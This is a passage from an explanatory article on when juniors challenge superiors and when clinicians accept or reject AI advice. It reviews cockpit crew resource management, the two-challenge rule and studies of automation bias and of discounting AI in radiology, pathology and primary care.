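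American courses worked less well in some other countries. In cultures with high "power distance", where people accept large differences in authority, juniors may avoid questioning a captain for fear of seeming disrespectful. Pilots from these cultures also tended to question automation less, as did pilots from cultures that prefer clear rules. Willingness to challenge a captain and willingness to overrule a machine may therefore share some causes, though differences between countries can't establish this for individual pilots.

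### Graded assertiveness and the two-challenge rule

In graded assertiveness, a speaker starts with a polite hint and moves in planned steps towards a command if the answer is inadequate. In the 1990s Robert Besco, an airline pilot and psychologist, described a version called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The flight engineer on Flight 173 could have used it at 17:50 as follows.

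| Step | What the speaker does | What the flight engineer might have said |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks a question that draws attention to the problem | "How many minutes of fuel do you want left when we land?" |
| Alert | States the problem and its consequence | "We have less than 5,000 pounds. That's about 20 minutes." |
| Challenge | Objects to the plan and offers another | "Fifteen more minutes is too long. We need to start the approach now." |
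| Emergency | Demands immediate action | "Captain, turn towards the airport now or the engines will stop." |

His actual warning was close to an alert. He gave it once, and when the plan didn't change, he went back to the task the captain had set him. A method like PACE gives a junior member a next step at that point. It also makes escalation less personal, because the captain has learned the same steps and can recognise them. In an urgent situation, the speaker can skip the early steps.

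The two-challenge rule tells a first officer to take control if the captain doesn't respond adequately to two challenges. Suppose an aircraft is descending too low and the first officer says, "We're below the approach path." The captain doesn't respond. The first officer says, "Captain, we're too low. Climb." If the captain still doesn't respond adequately, the first officer says, "I have control," and climbs. The rule also covers a captain who is unconscious or confused, since the first officer doesn't need to work out why the captain isn't answering.

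Hospitals have adapted the rule. A nurse might say, "This patient's notes list a penicillin allergy. Did you want a different antibiotic?" If the doctor dismisses this, the nurse restates it: "I'm concerned that this drug could cause a serious reaction." If the doctor dismisses the second warning too, the nurse takes the matter to a more senior doctor or a supervisor.

Junior staff in a hospital have less power than a first officer does. A first officer can fly the aircraft, but a nurse worried about an operation can't take over from the surgeon. The flight engineer on Flight 173 also couldn't take over. He had no flight controls, so he had to persuade one of the pilots.

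### What the training changed

People generally like crew resource management (CRM) training, and it changes what they say about teamwork. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations, in which participants rated the training about 4 out of 5 on average. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. In healthcare, *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) also found large effects on behaviour, but not enough evidence to tell whether patients did better.

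Attitudes are weak evidence of behavior, because a pilot may endorse speaking up and still say nothing to a captain. When Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course, support for its basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had refresher training. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected CRM altogether, and remedial courses didn't help much.

Behaviour is a better test, but crews who know that an examiner is assessing them may cooperate more than usual. Helmreich and colleagues therefore preferred to observe ordinary flights, with no consequences for the crew. These observations showed that CRM changed behaviour in the intended direction when it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But many pilots ignored what they had learned about automation, such as the need to check and acknowledge each other's changes to the flight computer.

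Accident rates would be the most convincing evidence of whether training works, but Helmreich and colleagues argue that airline accidents are too rare, and training programmes too varied, to isolate the effect of a course. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review led by the psychologist Eduardo Salas, examined 28 published accounts from aviation and other fields and described the true impact of CRM as "yet to be determined".

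Supporters of CRM often point to single cases. AVweb's *Close-Up* on the Portland accident describes a United DC-10 that lost its hydraulic systems over Iowa in 1989 and became almost uncontrollable. The crew and an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger worked together to reach Sioux City. More than 100 people died in the crash landing, but almost 200 survived. CRM is supposed to produce this kind of teamwork, but nobody can know how an untrained crew would have done.

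Speaking up is only one part of CRM, so studies that test it separately are more informative here. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 26 studies of hospital staff, of which only five gave clear results on training. Junior doctors spoke up more after training in two of the five, and more participants felt able to speak up in the other three.

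Experiments in anaesthesia have had mixed results. *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (Pian-Smith et al., 2009) found that trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more after learning the rule in a simulator. *Challenging Authority During an Emergency* (Friedman et al., 2017) randomly assigned trainees to a lesson on challenging superiors or to a different lesson. The first group challenged a senior's wrong decision more effectively in a simulated emergency.

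Training had no clear benefit for experienced doctors. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. In the simulation, they had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist. Those who had already attended the workshop were not significantly more likely to speak up to any of the three. One workshop may not change habits that experienced doctors have formed over years. Trainees may have more room to improve, or may be more inclined to do what an instructor has just taught them.

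### Why people hold back

Okuyama and colleagues found that hospital staff consider whether speaking up is safe for them and whether it will do any good. They may fear conflict, retaliation or looking incompetent, and they are less likely to raise a concern if they expect nobody to act on it. They also hesitate when the situation is ambiguous. Fear doesn't always follow formal rank. Some junior doctors depended so much on experienced nurses that they found it hard to refuse the nurses' requests, even when they strongly disagreed.

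People sometimes have good reasons to be indirect. Some nurses in the review gathered facts first, stressed that they wanted to help, or took a concern to a nurse manager instead of the person involved. For a problem that can wait an hour, this may work better than a confrontation. Similarly, Fischer and Orasanu found that when a mistake was highly embarrassing, pilots rated a hint as effective as a crew obligation statement. An indirect challenge lets the other person correct the mistake without losing face, but someone has to notice if the hint fails.

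The problem persists in aviation. Kimberly Perkins analysed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading US airline for a doctoral dissertation on "self-silencing". She argues that airlines should teach pilots skills they have not usually learned, including interpersonal communication and how to create psychological safety, the shared belief that people can take a social risk without being punished.

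### Speaking and listening

A challenge works only if one person speaks clearly and another takes the warning seriously. Assertiveness training addresses only the speaker. The flight engineer on Flight 173 did say that fifteen minutes was too long, and the captain carried on. A firmer warning might have changed his mind, but so might a habit of stopping to answer any crew member who questioned the plan.

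Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, argue that simulation research on silence in hospitals has focused almost entirely on making juniors braver. They recruited 13 senior obstetricians to make deliberate mistakes in simulated births while working with 26 nurses, midwives, trainees and family doctors who didn't know the mistakes were planned. The researchers told each obstetrician to arrive late, misjudge the baby's position, skip safety steps before a forceps delivery, ask for a drug that is dangerous for people with asthma, and leave during the crisis. The obstetricians were to behave as they might on a bad night, without bullying anyone.

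The obstetricians expected their colleagues to object, but the teams often went along with them. Several had thought of themselves as approachable because they were polite and didn't humiliate people. One said afterwards that it was humbling to see "how easy it is to railroad people". In interviews, participants said that senior doctors could make it easier to challenge them by being present on the ward, thinking aloud so that others could hear their doubts, and discussing their own mistakes. The researchers didn't test whether these habits lead to more challenges, and they didn't formally analyse the videos to count how many errors no one commented on.

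A randomised experiment in surgery provides stronger evidence that the senior person's behaviour affects whether juniors speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar et al., 2014), 55 medical students assisted in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others. When the surgeon later gave a mistaken instruction, 23 of the 28 encouraged students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%). This difference appeared without assertiveness training. The effect could be smaller in an established team, because students who have only just met a surgeon may be especially sensitive to such signals.

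In most of these experiments the senior person was wrong by design, so every challenge counted as a success. Real juniors are sometimes mistaken, and teams have to judge whether an objection is right. To find out whether a team's decisions improve, researchers would need to include cases in which the senior is right and the junior objects. Training can also make people rely too much on being corrected. Okuyama and colleagues describe a small study suggesting that staff may become less careful when they expect colleagues to catch their errors.

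## Clinicians who accept wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have adopted the method of the cockpit experiments, in which experimenters deliberately make the machine wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

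| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestions were wrong.

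The AI's suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as a training set and gave the radiologists a reason to trust later suggestions. In a hospital, clinicians are likely to see a good system's first error after a similar run of correct answers, when they may have stopped checking. But every radiologist had the same run of correct advice, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their accepting wrong advice later.

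The researchers simulated the AI and chose how many errors it made and which mammograms they fell on. The study can therefore show how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, but not how often they would be misled at work. A real system's mistakes might be easier to spot, or they might fall on the images that people also find hardest.

The table also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the lost benefit of correct ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two, because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced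 readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by missing a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' gaze. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical radiologist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly, much like the air traffic controllers who missed a conflict their aid had failed to flag.

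### Advice that physicians could ignore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

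Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, and the gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

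These averages cover all six cases, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could mislead only those who did.

The trial shows that the course and the freedom to ignore the AI weren't enough to prevent errors. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because all of the physicians had taken it. Nor did any group work without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may again be missed help. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to prompt more scrutiny.)

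### Why feedback didn't correct the doctors

Physicians diagnosing written cases don't find out what happened to the patient. If they did, they might learn to distrust a faulty AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who saw the outcome of every decision.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of the AI's label. The labels therefore didn't predict who would benefit from the drug, and the physicians could have discovered this from the outcomes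 they saw.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well it worked in each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' average rating was too high for the patients labelled highly sensitive, at 69.5, but nearly right for the others, at 51.

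The physicians didn't learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong, partly because following the labels made them look accurate. At these treatment rates, an average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients alone, which was about 70% in both groups (19 in 27 and 12 in 17). Few people would keep such a tally in their heads while the two kinds of patient appeared in random order.

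The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. The 20-point difference reflects deference to the AI's labels. The belief that the drug worked at all is not clearly deference. Psychologists call it a causal illusion. When most patients get better anyway, many recoveries follow a dose, and people tend to credit the drug without checking how untreated patients did.

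The physicians had some excuse for accepting the AI's labels, since nobody told them whether it had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed it had. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and one doctor's experience with 60 patients would rarely be reason enough to doubt a well-tested system. Still, these physicians had no background knowledge of the disease, so the outcomes were the only evidence they could use to check the labels. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public produced the same pattern.

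Clinicians also accepted many wrong recommendations when they received more direct feedback. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations on 21 short cases. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost 10 points. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

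This feedback had a different weakness: learning that the AI had just made a mistake gave little help in judging its next recommendation. Here the AI was right on 10 cases and wrong on 11, and the next recommendation concerned a different patient with a different problem. In the drug experiments, by contrast, a physician who worked out that the labels were worthless could ignore them for every later patient.

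### How often clinicians give up a right answer

An error counts as a deference failure only if the clinician would have been right alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) therefore had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 tissue images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because a common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells.

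In 67 of the 560 decisions made with AI, an expert crossed the cutoff to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The harmful changes made up about 7% of all decisions, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The experts' average error still fell with the AI, from about 14 percentage points to 12.

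Some of the 38 reversals may not have been due to deference. Experts often change their estimate when they see the same image again, and nobody repeated the task without AI to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280 decisions in each condition, but they seemed to be worse under time pressure. In those cases the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 reversals in each condition, though, a few extreme estimates could account for much of the difference. Across all the images, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. Time pressure may therefore make experts correct the AI's figure less, even if it doesn't affect whether they end up on the wrong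 side of the cutoff.

Harm was much less common in a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI system that reads lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists reviewed 658 cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, which produced 5,264 pairs of answers. They were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the AI. They were wrong alone but right with the AI in 477 pairs, and right alone but wrong with the AI in only 32.

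The AI displayed a wrong answer in just 120 of the 5,264 decisions. In 93 of these the pathologist's final answer matched the AI's, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without it. That leaves 12 cases in which a pathologist who had been right alone gave the AI's wrong answer. The same trial can therefore yield very different rates of deference:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
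| Right answers replaced by the AI's wrong one, among all decisions | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| The same, among decisions where the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| The same, among decisions where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone | 12 of at most 39 (at least 30%) |
| Final answers that matched the AI's wrong one | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |

The third row is an estimate from the published counts. With the AI's help, the pathologists were right in 26 of the 120 cases and gave some other wrong answer in one. Without it, they could have been right in at most 39 cases, those 27 plus the 12 reversals.

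Guo and colleagues describe the 77.5% as the rate at which pathologists adopted the AI's error, which overstates the AI's influence because many of them would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors training in breast imaging, uses a similarly broad definition, counting any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. The 7% in the tumour-cell study is comparable only with the first row.

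Harm across all decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong when the clinician would have been right, and how often the clinician then yields. In the CORA study of dermatology questions, the physicians yielded in 17 of 48 such cases, or 35%. The lung pathologists using PulmoFoundation yielded in at least 30%, so they weren't clearly better at resisting bad advice. Yet harmful reversals made up 2.3% of all decisions with CORA and 0.2% with PulmoFoundation. Most of that tenfold difference arose because PulmoFoundation was rarely wrong where the pathologist was right.

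### What the experiments did differently

| Study | When clinicians answered alone | Wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Never | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 correct ones | 20% to 46% accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| Qazi and colleagues | Never | 3 of 6 cases | Scores 14 points lower over all six cases |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Never | 11 of 21 cases | 50% of wrong advice accepted |
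| Rosbach and colleagues | Two weeks earlier | Inaccurate on about half of the images | Harmful reversals in 7% of all decisions |
| Guo and colleagues | In a separate session | 2.3% of decisions | Harmful reversals in 0.2% of all decisions |

The highest figures come from experiments in which the clinicians never answered alone. This is partly because such experiments can't exclude people who would have been wrong anyway. But answering first may also make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for injuries and disease on X-rays of arms and hands immediately before they saw a real AI's diagnosis. The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations. On those, the participants' accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 57.5% after they saw the diagnosis,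 a drop that was not statistically significant.

People may be more willing to defend an answer they have just committed to. But this AI also performed so poorly that users had good reason to doubt it, and the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of answering first.

The share of wrong advice matters for a similar reason. An AI that is wrong in a third or half of cases can mislead people often, but they also have many chances to notice that it is unreliable.

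Checking the advice was also harder than reading a cockpit gauge. The radiologists could see the mammogram, but recognising a wrong category takes much the same skill as reading the image unaided. The nurses had only a short description of the patient, and diagnosis isn't usually their job.

No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, and some participants may have taken less care than they would at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs, while large trials with real patients have found benefits. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The trial wasn't designed to count how often radiologists followed a wrong suggestion, but any cancers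 they missed by doing so were fewer than the extra ones they found.

### Stated trust and actual acceptance

People sometimes accept advice that they say they don't trust. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. After adjustment for other factors, wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than correct ones, even though participants did not yet know which were which.

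The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four correct ones. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust dropped from 5.38 to 3.56 at that point, but 16 of the 34 participants accepted the recommendation anyway. Over the whole experiment, participants accepted about 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some degree. (The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, the share of wrong advice accepted rises slightly, to 52%.)

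These averages don't prove that anyone knowingly accepted wrong advice, because the people who accepted it may have been the ones who trusted it. But a person can also doubt advice and still accept it, especially if they can't check it and have no better diagnosis to offer.

In the first drug experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or had more positive attitudes to AI, didn't follow its labels significantly more than the others either. Vinas and colleagues suggest that attitudes people aren't aware of may matter more than the ones they report. Another possibility is that following a label is the easiest thing to do when nothing else distinguishes one patient from another.

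Clinicians' confidence can also mislead them. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they felt while using it, the closer they moved to its estimates. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a BI-RADS category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A second look at the image can justify more confidence, but if the doctor hasn't checked the AI's output, its agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the AI is reliable.

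### Whether experience protects clinicians

Experienced clinicians are usually better at resisting wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups. The false aneurysms did not affect how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable. When the X-ray system was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers.

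Experienced clinicians may accept wrong advice less often because they are better at recognising it, or because they give less weight to all advice, including good advice. The tumour-cell study offers some support for the second explanation. Its more experienced experts moved less towards the AI's estimates in general, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that this could lead them to underuse accurate advice.

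The nurses and physicians who judged AI recommendations offer some support for the first. Those with more than 10 years' experience reported a larger difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations. This was an exploratory result about reported trust, not about which recommendations they accepted.

Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain from AI advice. In the lung trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among junior pathologists and 4.4 among senior ones. A hospital that told its juniors to disregard the AI would protect them from its errors but lose most of that improvement. The loss would outweigh the protection with an AI as accurate as PulmoFoundation, but might not with one that was wrong as often as the X-ray system.

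Experience helps only if it is relevant to the decision. The physicians in the drug experiments had been practising for more than 10 years on average, but none had seen a patient with Lyndsay syndrome. They could not use their medical knowledge to judge independently who would respond to the drug, and they followed the labels much as members of the public had. A specialist faces a milder version of the same problem when an AI gives advice outside their field or on a rare disease they have seen only a few times.

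## Clinicians who reject correct AI advice

Clinicians can make more errors by rejecting an AI's correct advice than by accepting its mistakes. In the CORA study, physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, but they didn't adopt CORA's right answer in 61 cases where they were initially wrong. The imbalance was larger in the PulmoFoundation trial, where pathologists replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one in only 12 decisions. The published counts imply that pathologists using the AI made about 440 wrong decisions, and that the AI hadn't given a wrong answer in about 345 of them.

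Rejecting correct AI advice is harder to detect than automation bias. When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, an investigator can point to the software's mistake, but if the doctor dismisses a correct one, there is no such mistake to find and the result looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Unless the hospital records the AI's suggestion, nobody who reviews the case will learn that the AI gave the right diagnosis.

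### Early trials with GPT-4

In late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases to diagnose. One group could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and the other had only conventional reference sources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did better alone (summarised in Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*).

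The physicians may have missed GPT-4's correct diagnoses rather than rejected them. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with a language model. The clinicians mostly used it to look up facts or to confirm what they already thought. They tended to scan its output for a single confirming detail and move on, so they could miss a better diagnosis further down the page. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note.

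A second trial, with 92 physicians, had a better result. It covered management decisions, the choice of tests and treatments, which often have no single right answer. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and spent more time on each case. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes their decisions as safer. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so the physicians added nothing measurable to its answers.

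Goh and colleagues also tested directly whether physicians change their minds in response to AI advice. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw GPT-4's advice or asked it their own questions, and could then revise their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman. The largest gains came on the first question, where only 12% had initially chosen to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department.

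These physicians didn't dismiss the AI's advice without considering it. However, they all saw the same case. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. GPT-4 couldn't read the heart tracing, so the researchers described the abnormality to it in words. This gave it an advantage over the physicians, some of whom seem to have missed the abnormality on the image.

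### How good the overrides were

Later studies recorded what happened when clinicians and an AI disagreed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, specialists and trainees diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They made 1,300 assessments and initially disagreed with the AI in 499.

| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Right when they rejected it |
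|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Clinicians were right in 379 of 395 cases (96%) when they accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 33 of 104 (32%) when they rejected it. The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as the senior residents, but their rejections were no more accurate.

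The counts imply a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of at least 84% and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of about 70%. Both are higher than in the CORA study, so these clinicians were fairly good at using the AI. Still, in 71 cases they rejected its advice and ended with a wrong diagnosis. The AI may also have been wrong in some of these, because it and the clinician can make different mistakes about the same ear.

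Researchers have also compared AI recommendations with physicians' decisions in real urgent-care video visits. The Jerusalem Post reports that expert evaluators rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions. The AI scored higher in 21% of visits and the physician in 11%, and they tied in the rest. The physicians could consult the AI's recommendations during the visit, but they didn't necessarily read and reject the better ones. According to *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), the system withheld its recommendation when its confidence was low, an option the physicians didn't have.

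### Whether the AI label causes the discount

Clinicians might discount advice because it comes from an AI, or because they would be wary of any new source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each physician read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of infection, decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, saw a positive or negative result and then answered again. One group believed the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine strip test, while the other believed it came from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's records.

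The researchers gave both results the same sensitivity (80% of infected patients would get a positive result) and the same specificity (60% of uninfected patients would get a negative one). A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one, 80% against 40%, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely in an infected patient, 20% against 60%, so it should cut the odds to a third of their previous value.

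Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. In the AI group, 34% of physicians barely changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

The discount fell mainly on negative results. For a physician who starts by thinking that infection is as likely as not, the researchers' statistical model implies these revised estimates:

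| Result | Bayes' rule | Dipstick group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians in the AI group seem to have treated positive and negative results as equally informative, though a negative result should have changed their judgment more. Even those who regularly used the AI's results made this mistake. The mistake also affected treatment. Physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a plan to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Ignoring a negative AI result can mean giving antibiotics to someone without a bacterial infection, even if it feels cautious.

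The physicians' comments help explain why some ignored the tool. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on, while those who ignored it were more likely to say that they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked. One called it "a computer program based on data and not clinical practice". National records showed no meaningful link between ignoring the tool and the quality of a clinic's antibiotic prescribing, though physicians who used the AI's results tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by email and video.

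The experiment can't separate distrust of AI from unfamiliarity, because the dipstick was familiar and the AI tool was new. Danish doctors learn that a negative dipstick of this kind helps to rule out infection, and they had no such rule for the AI. A comparison with an unfamiliar laboratory test would help to separate the two explanations. The physicians may also have been partly right to give the AI result less weight. The tool used patient records, and the physicians had already taken the patient's other illnesses and prescriptions into account. If the result partly repeated that information, it deserved less weight than a fresh urine test.

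Labelling the same advice as AI rather than human does not always make people discount it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty received written consultation advice. They rated the advice as highly, and adopted it at nearly the same rate, whether they believed it came from AI or from human specialists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar result among members of the public, who revised their answers about equally whether the same advice was labelled human or AI.

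These results may differ because doctors can judge a written consultation on its content, but can judge a bare "positive" or "negative" only by its source and stated accuracy. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. Also, treating both labels equally doesn't mean that the doctors accepted the right advice.

### Too little weight and double counting

Radiologists also give an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading of the same image, according to 2023 research by Nikhil Agarwal and other economists. The research found a second mistake, correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping evidence as independent. If a radiologist and an AI both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

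Huang and colleagues found correlation neglect in Denmark too. In a second set of cases, they showed physicians an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. They told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick added no new information. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the two results were independent. In cases with weak symptoms, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions.

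The same clinician can therefore underrate an AI and then become overconfident when something else appears to confirm its advice. Telling doctors to trust AI more would not correct that overconfidence and could make it worse.

### Good and bad reasons to override

A doctor with information the AI lacks has a good reason to overrule it. The patient may have mentioned a new drug that isn't in the records, or may look much sicker than the test results suggest. Huang and colleagues argue that, for experts in general, departing from an algorithm's recommendation isn't necessarily an error if the expert has private information.

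A doctor can also take an AI's result fully into account and still not act on it. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a urinary infection at 10% and the Danish AI tool gives a positive result. That result doubles the odds, which raises the chance to only about 18%, so waiting for a laboratory test may still be sensible. The record would show a positive AI result and no prescription, which could look like stubbornness.

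Clinicians have good reason to doubt a system because of its past false alarms on the same kind of case, but not because of one memorable mistake on a different problem. A system's record can also become outdated when its maker changes the system. In the chest-pain trial, GPT-4 consistently gave the same advice, but when the researchers repeated the case with versions available in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within a few days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

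Cost can also justify overriding AI advice. Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that the tests and referrals language models recommended in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Some of the extra tests might have found something, so the higher cost doesn't prove that the physicians were right to do less.

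General distrust of computers and attachment to a first answer are poor reasons to reject AI advice. But an observer can rarely tell from a single override why the clinician made it, and a careless override can turn out to be right. A hospital could learn more by collecting many overrides and checking how often the clinician and the AI were each right. The junior residents in the ear study were right in only 8 of their 48 rejections, which suggests that they should have had a specific reason before overruling the AI.

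### Malpractice and the pressure to agree

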